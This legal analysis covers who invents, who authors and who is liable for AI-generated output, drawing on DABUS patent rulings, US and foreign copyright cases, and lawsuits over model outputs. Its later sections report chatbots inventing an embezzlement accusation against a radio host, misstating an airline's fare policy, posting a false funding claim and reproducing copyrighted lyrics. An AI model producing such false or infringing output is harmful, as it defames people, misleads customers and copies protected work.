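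Thaler's applications reached 18 jurisdictions. Brooks Kushman found no patent office that conducts full examination and had accepted a machine as an inventor by July 2026. India refused Thaler's application on April 15, 2026, according to Global Law Experts, and Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India's DABUS Position* (2026) reports an appeal. According to Mondaq's *AI Inventor Coming to Canada*, a Canadian court decision was expected during 2026. Most of the other stages below come from The Artificial Inventor Project's list of March 2026.

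| Where | Outcome so far | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Patent issued in 2021, naming DABUS as inventor | Final; the office checks only formalities |
| European Patent Office | Refused DABUS, then refused Thaler | Appeals board upheld the second refusal in February 2026 |
| Japan | Refused; the appeal court left the issue to the legislature | Final |
| Israel, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia | Refused | Final |
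| Canada | Refused in June 2025 | Appeal before the Federal Court |
| India | Refused in April 2026 | Appeal before the Delhi High Court |
| New Zealand | Refused | Thaler has permission for a further appeal |
| China, South Korea, Brazil | Refused | Appeals pending |
| Singapore | No decision | Awaiting examination |

Germany also registered a utility model, a lesser right that the office grants without full examination, in 2022.

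### Kim's objection and Abbott's reply

Daria Kim, a legal scholar at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, argues that machines do not invent alone. People frame the problem, set up the system and select an output worth pursuing, so calling the result "AI-generated" hides their part in it. If she is right, the inventor is among those people and the law needs no new category.

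Kim's objection is harder to apply to DABUS than to most systems, because Thaler denies that anyone framed a problem. Selection is also hard to assess, because the Swiss judges don't mention how many other ideas DABUS produced, and picking one good idea out of a thousand contributes much more than forwarding the only one. With a current chat model, the user normally does frame the problem, though perhaps in one vague sentence, and the model can rank its own suggestions. The objection shows that people are nearly always involved, but their involvement can be very slight.

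Kim (2025), in *The Illusory Standard of Significant Human Contribution to AI-Assisted Inventions*, criticized the German court for accepting Thaler's note about DABUS while ignoring its substance, which cast doubt on whether he was the inventor. If "any human would do", she warned, the named inventor could become a legal fiction, especially where nobody is likely to contest the claim. German law relies largely on rival inventors to correct a false name, and DABUS will not bring a claim.

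Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey who argued Thaler's case in the American and British courts, defends patents for inventions without a human inventor. Although DABUS itself needs no incentive, he and his colleagues argue that patents would encourage people to build and fund inventive AI, and would persuade companies to publish results they might otherwise keep secret. Patents would also help bring products to market. Most of the cost of a new medicine, for example, comes from clinical testing, which costs the same whether a person or a machine found the molecule.

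The Federal Circuit called Thaler's policy arguments speculative and without basis in the statute. The point about medicines is a good argument for changing the statute, but it supports giving some exclusive right to whoever pays for the trials, which doesn't require calling a machine an inventor. Abbott's side probably has a stronger argument about honesty. Applicants get no patent if they admit that no human invented something, but they will often get one if they keep quiet and sign the form.

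### What conception requires

In the United States, a person who signs that form is claiming to have conceived the invention. Conception is the mental part of inventing. Courts define it as having in mind "a definite and permanent idea" of the whole, working invention. That definition dates to an 1890 treatise, and the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) repeats it.

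Conception requires a particular solution, clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research. Wanting a drug that shrinks a certain tumor is not enough, nor is planning to screen 10,000 compounds for one. The inventor of a new chemical must know its structure and a workable way to make it, but doesn't have to make it personally. A technician who synthesizes the compound by following instructions is therefore not an inventor.

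People who stumble on something without noticing it haven't conceived it, because conception requires them to recognize and appreciate what they have found. In unpredictable fields such as chemistry, an inventor may complete the conception only when an experiment succeeds.

Several people can share a conception. Courts then apply three conditions from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case, and each person must meet all of them:

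1. The person contributed significantly to the conception or, in some cases, to making the invention work.
2. The contribution was not insignificant in quality compared with the whole invention.
3. The person did more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

### From contributor to instrument

The USPTO has given two different accounts of how these rules apply to AI. Both are guidance for its examiners and don't bind the courts.

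The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) extended the *Pannu* factors to one person working with an AI system. That person had to contribute significantly to every claim in the patent, much as if the system were a human collaborator. The office acknowledged that an AI system may do things that would count as inventing if a human did them. It also accepted that some inventions might therefore have no inventor, and said examiners should reject claims to them.

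Under the 2024 guidance, a person who only presented a problem to a system might not qualify as an inventor, but someone who constructed a prompt to draw out a particular solution could. A person who only recognized the value of an output was "not necessarily" an inventor, particularly if its usefulness was obvious to others in the field. Owning or overseeing the system did not by itself make someone an inventor.

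The office also said that developers could be inventors if they designed, built or trained a system "in view of a specific problem to elicit a particular solution" and that work contributed significantly to the invention. It drew on a 2020 ruling about cancer treatments that block a protein called PD-1. Two scientists had discovered how PD-1 and its partner protein suppress the immune response, and had found the partner on human tumors. The court made them joint inventors of the treatment even though they hadn't thought of using antibodies against PD-1 to treat tumors. By analogy, a team that trained a model to find molecules for a particular target might have supplied an essential building block of whatever the model found.

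In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew all of this guidance. It now says the *Pannu* factors apply only between people. An AI system is not a person, so a scientist working alone with one has no possible joint inventor, and the only issue is whether the scientist conceived the invention. The USPTO calls AI systems "instruments used by human inventors" and compares them to laboratory equipment and research databases. It no longer mentions people who build or train a system for a specific problem, though they may still qualify as inventors under the ordinary rules.

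CONTU used the same word in 1978 when it called the computer an "inert instrument". In its new guidance, the office is less confident than CONTU in one respect, because it concedes that these instruments may "generate ideas", which microscopes don't do. The office addresses this difficulty by citing cases in which people took ideas from books or colleagues and remained inventors, but in those cases they still conceived the inventions themselves.

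### Who conceived the molecule?

Suppose a scientist asks a general-purpose model to suggest therapies for a rare disease. The model returns the complete structure of a new molecule and a method for making it. The scientist has never thought of anything like it, and the people who developed the model have never heard of the disease. Tests later confirm that the molecule works.

The model is not an inventor in any of the countries discussed above, except perhaps formally in South Africa. The developer's claim is almost as weak. None of its employees had a definite idea of the molecule, so none of them conceived it. Even the generous 2024 passage would not have helped them, because they didn't train the model with this problem in mind. The molecule could not have been devised without their work, but that doesn't make them inventors, since the same is true of the people who built the computers.

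Before the model produced its output, the scientist had only a goal. After reading the output, the scientist had a definite idea of the complete molecule and knew how to make it. It is hard to say whether this counts as conception. It would not if a human chemist had supplied the same answer, because someone who learns of an invention from its inventor has not conceived it. The 2024 guidance treated the model's output similarly, so the scientist would probably not have been an inventor under that guidance.

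The 2025 guidance can support either answer. If the model is like a microscope, the scientist didn't learn the idea from an earlier inventor and may be the first person to have it. But the office also says that the traditional test still applies, and that the AI remains a tool of a human who "conceived the claimed invention". A person who asked broadly for therapies and copied down the reply didn't work out any part of the solution. On the more natural reading, nobody conceived the molecule, so it has no inventor and no valid US patent can cover it. Comparing the model to a microscope doesn't change this, because the comparison doesn't turn the scientist's general request into a specific idea.

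Small changes to the story could change the result. If the molecule turned out to damage the liver and the scientist worked out which part to replace, the scientist would have a good claim to have conceived the improved version. If the scientist conceived a new way of giving the drug, the scientist could claim that method but still not the original molecule. If the developer's staff had built the model to find drugs for this disease and narrowed the search to one family of compounds, they would have a better case, but under the 2025 guidance they would still need to show that they shared in the conception.

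The scientist's chances are better in Europe. Under the German ruling, starting the search and selecting the result might be enough. The Swiss judges would probably give weight to recognizing the molecule's value, but Thaler had also supplied data and trained his system, and they relied on all three.

### Patents already granted

No court appears to have invalidated a granted patent because its invention lacked a human inventor. Thaler's cases all concerned applications, and they were easy to decide because he said that no human had made the inventions. Other applicants have good reason to name a person, and the USPTO presumes that the people named are the real inventors.

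A challenge would more likely come from a company accused of infringement, which could demand the patent owner's records and search them for the prompt that produced the invention. Such a case may take years to arrive, but investors already have a reason to care. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that uncertainty about who invented an AI-assisted invention is a distinct legal risk and should lower the price buyers are willing to pay for the invention.

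## Who is the author of what a trained model produces?

Copyright is much easier to get than a patent. In the United States, it begins as soon as someone creates a work, and no examiner has to approve it. But it covers only the expression of an idea, such as the particular words, lines or colors, and not the idea itself. Anyone may paint a cat reading a newspaper, as long as they don't copy somebody else's painting of one. So the person who had the idea for a picture isn't its author unless they also determined how it looks, and people who use image models leave much of that to the model.

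### A photograph of Oscar Wilde

The leading American case on authorship and machines concerns a photograph. In 1882 Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, made a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and a lithographic company copied it 85,000 times. The company argued that a photograph is a mechanical reproduction of whatever is in front of the lens and therefore has no author.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884). Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression he wanted. The justices concluded that the picture came from his "own original mental conception", to which he had given visible form.

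This kind of conception is looser than the complete and definite idea that patent law requires, since Sarony didn't need to foresee every fold in Wilde's coat. But he had a picture in mind, and his own choices made the photograph look like it. The justices expressly declined to rule on ordinary photographs, in which the photographer may arrange nothing.

They also discussed an English case from the previous year, *Nottage v. Jackson*. The owners of a London photography business had sent an employee to photograph the Australian cricket team, then registered themselves as the picture's authors. The English judges held that the author was the man who took the negative. One judge described an author as the "effective cause" of the picture, and another as its "inventive or mastermind". Both descriptions have reappeared in arguments about AI, but the owners lost even though they had arranged the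 sitting and employed the photographer.

### What *Thaler v. Perlmutter* decided

In 1956 the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register "Push Button Bertha", a song that a Datatron computer composed, because no human had created it. Hedrick recounts this in a history of the debate over who should own such works. In 1973 the Office wrote into its rules that a work needs a human author to receive copyright. Lawyers now call this the human authorship requirement.

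Stephen Thaler challenged the rule with *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture he described on the application form as "Created autonomously by machine". He named his "Creativity Machine" as the author and himself as the owner. The Office refused to register the picture, and Thaler sued its head, Shira Perlmutter.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in March 2025. The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the judges inferred what an author is from the Act's other provisions. Authors own their copyright from the moment of creation, so they must be able to own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and certain rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children. An owner has to sign a document to transfer a copyright, and the Act protects unpublished works regardless of the author's nationality or domicile. Machines have no property, lifespan, family,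 signature or nationality. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as things that people own, use and repair.

The judges conceded that none of these attributes is essential. Many authors have no children, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books though the law barred them from owning the copyrights. The argument rests on all the provisions together, and it convincingly explains what Congress meant in 1976.

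The court's argument about intention matters more for attribution. The Act defines a joint work as one whose authors intend to merge their contributions, and the judges inferred that authors have intentions. "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything," they wrote. They cited no evidence about how the Creativity Machine works, and their interpretation of the statute didn't require any. Even if the quoted sentence is true of every machine, it only rules out the machine as an author and doesn't show that the developer or anyone else intended the picture.

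The judges relied on the Office's own rule as well as CONTU's report. The rule was already in force when Congress passed the Act, so they inferred that Congress had accepted this meaning of "author".

Thaler relied on a dictionary that defines an author as "one that originates or creates something". The judges rejected this reading because copyright law refers to an author's widow, which would make no sense for a machine. He also claimed authorship as the machine's employer, but this failed because no human employee had created the picture. He warned that requiring a human author would discourage creativity. The judges replied that his machine does not respond to economic incentives, and that people who use AI can still get copyright in their own work. They added that Congress could address machines like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, if they are ever built.

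### What it left open

Thaler eventually argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. This was the only argument in the case that bore directly on developers, and the D.C. Circuit never considered it. He had repeatedly told the Copyright Office that the picture lacked traditional human authorship, and changed his position only in court. The trial judge held that he had waived the argument by not raising it in time. His appeal brief disputed this in a single sentence, which the appeal judges found inadequate.

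The judges left some room for developers. They wrote that the author must be a human being, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", and the person who "created" an AI system is its developer. But they were explaining that the rule doesn't exclude such people, and they didn't discuss what a developer would have to contribute to count as the author.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026, without comment. This ended the case without a ruling on whether the lower court was right. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) mistakenly describes the denial as agreement with the lower court. The D.C. Circuit's decision binds the federal trial court in Washington, but courts elsewhere in the country can choose whether to follow it. The government had told the justices that the case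 raised no broader question about works that people create using AI.

### How much control a prompt gives

Unlike Thaler, most people who generate a picture type a description of what they want. In its January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users of current, generally available technology enough control to make them authors. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the model determines how to express them.

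The Office illustrated this with a prompt for a "bespectacled cat in a robe reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe". According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the resulting picture contained what the prompt described, but the prompt had not specified the cat's breed, coloring, pose or facial expression, or the human hand that also appeared. The Office does not think repeated prompting helps, because it gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, quotes the Office's comparison of this process to "re-rolling" dice.

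Artists who work with chance are an obvious problem for this argument. Jackson Pollock did not plan every splash of paint, and a wildlife photographer can't control where a fox stands. The National Law Review points out that many artists build small random acts into their work. The Office replied that these people still control the execution, and that what matters is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome".

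The distinction is reasonable, but it weakens the Office's own evidence. The Office relies heavily on the fact that one prompt can produce many different pictures, which mainly shows that the outcome is unpredictable. Pollock could also have repeated the same movements and produced a different painting. The better reason for treating him differently is that his arm put the paint on the canvas, whereas a user who types "cat" does nothing to determine the shape of the cat's ears.

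Photography is harder to distinguish from prompting. Someone who holds up a phone, takes thirty pictures in three seconds and keeps the best one has made very few choices, yet people generally assume the picture has an author. Courts deal with this partly by limiting what the copyright covers. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), a federal appeals court considered a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders. The photographer's rights did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church and blue sky behind them. If courts treated prompts the same way, a user might get narrow rights in whatever choices are visible in the picture, instead of none.

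The Office prefers to compare prompting to commissioning a painting, where a collector doesn't become the painter even by rejecting several attempts. It adds that someone who works with a human artist can oversee and understand the artist's contribution, and might even become a joint author. The law firm Perkins Coie objects that the Office never clearly explains why an AI user with enough influence over the result could not do the same. This is a fair criticism of a general rule, though most prompts probably wouldn't give the user enough influence.

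The Office left open the possibility that prompts could one day make a user the author. It said that "a different conclusion may be called for" if users can control the output so closely that the system no longer fills in details they left unspecified.

### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won first place in a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. To make it, he entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney, a system that generates images from text. He then edited the picture in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The Copyright Office offered to register his own additions if he disclaimed the part that Midjourney generated. Allen refused and sued in Colorado.

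He argues that the picture expresses his own conception, as Sarony's portrait expressed Sarony's, even though he used a machine. He says the Office is holding AI users to a stricter standard than photographers, who get copyright even when luck plays a large part. In his motion, quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he adds that nobody could call the picture "garden variety" when it won a state competition.

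The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) accepts that the picture is original enough and that Allen worked hard on it, but says that neither makes him the author. Allen described his prompts as covering such things as the subject, tone, colors, composition and period, which the Office classes as ideas. The Office also cites Midjourney's documentation as evidence against him. The company warned users that anything they left out would be "randomized", and that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. In one example, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owls with different shapes, shades and eyes.

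The number of prompts helps Allen's case less than it might seem to. Choosing one picture out of 624 takes no more information than answering ten yes-or-no questions, which is too little to determine much of a picture full of costumed figures. The prompts themselves conveyed more than that. The government says there is no sign that the first 623 affected how Midjourney processed the last one, but they could still have affected Allen, who saw each result and could learn what to write next. But nobody can compare his instructions with the result, because he declined to disclose the prompts on the grounds that doing so might be like explaining a magic trick.

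Allen also relies on a 1951 ruling about engravings, *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts*. The judges remarked that if a clap of thunder made a copyist's hand slip, the copyist could adopt the accidental variation and copyright it. The government replies that the slip would still come from the copyist's own hand, and that merely approving expression doesn't make someone its author. The government's reading is probably stronger, and Allen himself concedes that picking a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. But the government's comparison with commissioned art is also imperfect, because a commissioned painting has the painter as its author, while the government says the Midjourney image has no author at all.

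Both sides had finished their written arguments by early 2026, and Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) still described the case as pending in July. No ruling appears to have followed by early December. Even a clear ruling may not settle much about current tools, because the government says in a footnote that the case doesn't concern models released since early 2025 that let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. Allen's version of Midjourney only let him accept a whole image or reject it and try again.

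### Sahni's sunset

Ankit Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer in New Delhi, gave an AI painting app called RAGHAV a photograph he had taken of a sunset over a building and told it to use the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Copyright Office refused to register the result, *Suryast*, because the app had generated the expressive elements. On May 8, 2026, Sahni's side filed *Suryast v. Perlmutter* in a federal court in California.

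IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) suggests that Sahni's facts may be stronger than Allen's. The photograph is his own work and is still recognizable in the output. The Office's report accepts that an author keeps the copyright in human work that remains perceptible in a model's output. Sahni also says that the Office applied a blanket rule instead of examining what he did, which would make its refusal unlawful whether or not he is the author.

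According to the same article, it is unclear what the Office could ask Sahni to disclaim, since he supplied the photograph and chose the style. But the Office has already registered a similar picture, *Rose Enigma*. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses by hand and had a model turn the drawing into a realistic image. The Office registered it after Kashtanova disclaimed the realistic, three-dimensional rendering and the background lighting. Sahni could presumably disclaim the brushwork in the same way, since "like Van Gogh" is an idea and he didn't determine the individual strokes. His complaint is more persuasive as a claim to the composition than as a claim to the whole picture.

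The court does not appear to have ruled in this case either as of early December 2026. If Sahni wins, it may simply tell the Office to reconsider. He also faces a challenge in Canada, where the legal clinic CIPPIC (2025) is asking the Federal Court to cancel or correct a registration of *Suryast* because it lists an AI program as an author. That registration is hard to reconcile with his claim in the American case that he created the picture himself.

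### China, Britain and India

The Beijing Internet Court was much more generous to a user in *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023. Li had generated a portrait of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. Liu, a blogger, used it to illustrate a poem without permission. The court held that Li had made personal choices by selecting and ordering the prompts, setting the parameters and adjusting them after seeing the first results. It therefore recognized Li as the author and awarded Li 500 yuan, about $70.

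The judges also explained why the model's developer was not the author. The developer had not intended to create this picture, had not decided its content in advance and took no part in generating it. Its creative work had gone into making the tool. The model's license also stated that the developer claimed no rights in the outputs, but the court's other reasons would apply even to a developer that did claim them.

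Later Chinese courts have paid close attention to evidence of how the user worked. A court in Changshu protected a user's picture of a giant half-heart on a river; the user had revised the prompts and edited the result in Photoshop. In Zhangjiagang, a designer lost a claim over pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because she couldn't show that they reflected her original choices. The Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim in 2025 by someone who hadn't kept an adequate record of the process. These disputes were between users and alleged copiers, and no developer claimed authorship.

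Since 1988, British law has explicitly treated the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author of a computer-generated work that has no human author. The Artificial Inventor Project describes this author as a legal fiction. Parliament didn't say whether that person is the developer, who arranged for the model to exist, or the user, who arranged for the output.

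In the best-known case on the rule, *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), the judge held that the programmer of an arcade pool game was the author of the images on the screen. The programmer had designed the elements of the game and written the rules that generated each frame, while the player had contributed no artistic skill. The developer of an image model has usually done neither for a particular picture. If a user asks for a picture of an owl, the user has at least chosen the subject, while no one at the company drew the owl or wrote a rule for its eyes.

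The British government raised the possibility of abolishing the rule in a consultation that began in December 2024. One difficulty with the rule is that copyright normally requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, which is hard to apply to a work that by definition has no human author.

India has a similar provision, under which the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". Thaler applied there too, this time naming DABUS, the system behind his patent applications, as the author of *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Thyagarajan, in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, reports that the Indian Copyright Office refused the application in August 2026 but found that Thaler had himself caused the work to be created.

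Thaler had said that DABUS made the picture without a prompt, after he trained it on thesaurus entries, English sentences and photographs he had taken. The registrar, Unnat Pandit, replied that Thaler, not DABUS, had chosen the system's design, training method and inputs. "Autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work," he wrote, adding that the law recognizes the "mastermind" and not the autonomy of the tool.

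Pandit comes close to ruling that training a model can make someone the author of its output. His reasoning shows that Thaler helped to cause the picture by choosing the photographs and the training method, but not that Thaler had conceived anything like it, and Thaler denied being its author. Still, the Indian statute bases authorship on who caused the work, so causation may be enough there. The case was also easier to decide because Thaler was the only person involved. If he had sold DABUS to a customer who then typed a prompt, both would have helped to cause the picture, and the registrar would have had to choose between them.

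Thaler got no registration because he would not unconditionally correct the author's name. Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* that on November 26, 2026, the court asked for a response to his appeal and scheduled the next hearing for March 2027.

### Could the developer be the author?

For a developer to be the author under American law, one of its employees would need to have conceived the expression in the output, perhaps as loosely as Sarony conceived his portrait. That employee's choices in building the model would also need to have caused that expression and left little for the user's prompt to determine. The company could then become the author as the employer.

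Suppose an illustrator trains a small model on 300 of her own ink drawings, so that it produces her characters in her style of line whatever someone types. Her expression would be perceptible in the output, and by the reasoning in *Rose Enigma* she should have rights in that part of it. She would not necessarily be the author of a pose or background she had never imagined.

The developer of a general-purpose model has a much weaker claim to authorship. The Copyright Office's argument about control applies more strongly to developers than to users, because developers don't know what users will ask for. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the Office as observing that even expert researchers have only a limited ability to predict what a model will do. The recognizable expression in the model's output may also come from other people's work in the training data, which could make the developer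 an infringer instead of an author. Even when a developer's choices give a model a distinctive habit, that isn't enough to make the developer the author of the results, since nobody at OpenAI had conceived the goblin metaphors.

Some lawyers argue for the developer. An article on JD Supra contends that people who collect the data and train a model should own its outputs, because they "superintended the arrangements" and were the "effective cause". This is the language of *Nottage v. Jackson*, but the English judge applied it to the person who positioned the cricketers and formed the picture. The developer of a general-purpose model seems closer to the owners of the London studio, who made the photograph possible but lost the case.

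Developers rarely claim authorship of their models' outputs, and they have good commercial reasons not to. An advertising agency would hesitate to pay for a model if the developer owned every slogan the model wrote. OpenAI's terms of use assign to the user whatever rights the company has in an output, "if any", which leaves open whether it had any rights to assign.

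## Are a model's harmful outputs treated as its developer's own?

Developers may be held responsible for their models' outputs even if they claim no authorship in them. An output can itself be a wrong, such as when it copies a song, falsely accuses a company of fraud or commits someone to an absurd price. Companies facing claims over such outputs often argue that the user produced the output by asking for it. Courts have mostly rejected this argument but haven't agreed on what makes an output the company's own.

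### Watermarks nobody asked for

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, puts watermarks on the copies it displays online. Stability AI's image model, Stable Diffusion, sometimes generated pictures with imitations of these watermarks, and Getty sued Stability in the English High Court. A company infringes a trademark only if the company itself uses the mark, which requires "active behaviour" and direct or indirect control of the use. EU judges had held that Google, eBay and Amazon did not use a mark merely because advertisers or sellers used it through their services.

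Stability's lawyer argued that users were completely in control of the model, but conceded under questioning that this was an overstatement. In her November 2025 judgment, published by The National Archives, Joanna Smith accepted the evidence of an expert witness, Professor Farid. He said that if the model had never trained on pictures of dogs, a user could ask for a dog repeatedly without getting one. He added that an artist using Photoshop places every pixel, while someone using Stable Diffusion pushes a button and loses control over what comes out.

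Smith found that engineers don't directly control everything the model does but indirectly control much of it through the training data. The experts agreed that the watermarks appeared because the training images contained them. Stability said that no customer would want a watermark, since it spoils the picture. This hurt its case, because it is hard to argue that users control something that appears at random and that none of them wants. Smith concluded that only Stability had any meaningful control over the watermarks, even though it hadn't wanted them either.

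She considered each version of the model separately because the training data and filters varied. Stability had trained the later versions from scratch and chosen their data. She held that Stability took responsibility for the training data of the early versions, known as 1.x, by offering them through its own services. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that Stability was not responsible for an earlier version released on certain platforms. A company can therefore become answerable for training choices it didn't make if it deploys the model.

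Getty won very little. According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Smith found infringement under the rule on identical marks only for the 1.x models, and only for the marks of Getty's subsidiary iStock. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* reports that she called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". Getty also dropped its copyright claim about the outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025). Stability's ability to block these prompts is further evidence that users were not in sole control. Getty later got permission to appeal on the separate issue of whether the model itself is an infringing copy.

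### Lyrics, melodies and news articles

GEMA, a German society that manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that users were responsible because the lyrics could not appear without their input (Euronews, 2025). On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI was responsible.

The court's press release, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, gives several reasons for ruling against OpenAI. OpenAI had used the lyrics as training data, and simple prompts had been enough to produce them. OpenAI was also responsible for the models' architecture and for what they had memorized. Heuking (2025) adds that the court considered the lyrics too long for the outputs to match them by coincidence.

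The models needed both a prompt, as OpenAI rightly argued, and the training data to produce these lyrics, so the court had to choose between two causes. The simplicity of the prompts is a good reason to choose the training, because a user who asks for a song's lyrics supplies almost none of the words. OpenAI's appeal is pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

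GEMA's later case against the music generator Suno involved much more detailed prompts. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's complete original lyrics, its title and a style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" for "Forever Young". They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and four times for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA said it then picked the output that showed the copying most clearly. On July 31, 2026, the Munich court, LG München I (2026), still ordered Suno to stop reproducing such outputs and held it liable for damages. The prompts gave no melody, harmony or rhythm, and Suno had trained its models on recordings of all these songs.

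The EU's Court of Justice is considering its first generative AI case, according to *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* (McDermott, 2026). Like Company, an online news publisher, sued Google in Hungary over requests to its chatbot Bard (now Gemini) to summarize a specific web page (Wolters Kluwer, *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*). The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether a response containing protected text counts as a reproduction by the AI provider (Mondaq, *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*). Google's lawyer told the judges that its model "constructs text probabilistically" instead of retrieving stored passages, but conceded that such systems could still reproduce existing text (Hong, Courthouse News).

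On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar concluded that chatbots may infringe publishers' rights when they reuse press articles in real time, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. His opinion is advisory, and the judges have not yet ruled. A chatbot can fetch an article while answering even if the article was never in its training data. So the choice of training data can't determine who is responsible for this kind of copying, though control of the system that fetches the article might.

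### Who makes the copy in American law

In the United States, a company can infringe copyright without intending to or knowing about it. But to be directly liable, it has to do the copying itself, a requirement lawyers call volitional conduct. The idea goes back to a 1995 ruling about Netcom, an internet provider whose computers had automatically copied a user's messages. The judge held that there must be some element of "volition or causation", which is missing when somebody else merely uses a company's system to make a copy. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied the idea to a cable company's remote video recorders and decided that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy.

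The federal appeals court that covers California treats "volitional conduct" as a matter of causation rather than will, so the term is misleading. In a 2019 case about photographs on the property website Zillow, the court looked for evidence that the company had done more than operate its site in general, such as selecting the material or instigating the copying.

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in California in June 2025, and Warner Bros. sued it that September. Midjourney could argue that a user who types "Batman" selects the character and instigates the copy. The studios could reply that the company chose the training pictures and the user supplied only a name. Their reply is stronger when the user names no character, and Warner Bros. alleges that a request for a classic comic book superhero battle was enough to produce its characters. The comparison with a video recorder also fits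 such a request poorly, because a cable customer chooses a particular program to copy, while this user might not have wanted a copy of anything.

No court appears to have decided how volitional conduct applies to Midjourney. A recent dispute in the case concerns secondary liability, or liability for other people's infringement. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited this liability for internet service providers, and Midjourney has used the ruling to try to narrow the lawsuit. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios say the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. Whether Midjourney or its users make the copies could therefore determine whether the studios must prove intent.

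### Air Canada's chatbot and ChatGPT's invented lawsuit

After a death in the family in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. Air Canada refused to pay the difference and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

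In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia small-claims tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

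Moffatt v. Air Canada offers little guidance on whether a developer is responsible for a model's outputs, though it is often cited as a ruling on AI. Air Canada deployed the chatbot, and whoever built it was not a party to the case. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a trained model.

OpenAI both developed and deployed the model in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), and it won the case. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had given ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT warned that it couldn't open the link, but eventually produced a summary saying the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

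OpenAI relied heavily on its warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong. The Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, agreed that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact. She also found that Walters had suffered no damage he could recover for, and that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters had argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a system it knew could invent facts. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, a duty to compensate regardless of fault or intent.

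The judge's finding on fault is the most useful of the three for other developers. Walters counted as a public figure, so he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. No employee knew that ChatGPT was writing about him. Courts that look only for knowledge of the particular sentence will almost never find it at a company whose model writes millions of sentences a day. Negligence is easier to prove because it can be based on how the company trained and tested the model and what warnings it gave, but Walters failed to prove that too.

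### When a false statement is the company's own

German courts can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding that they were at fault. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary order against xAI, whose chatbot Grok posts answers on the social network X. Grok had falsely written that taxpayers' money funded Campact, a German campaigning organization. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by letting it appear on Grok's account.

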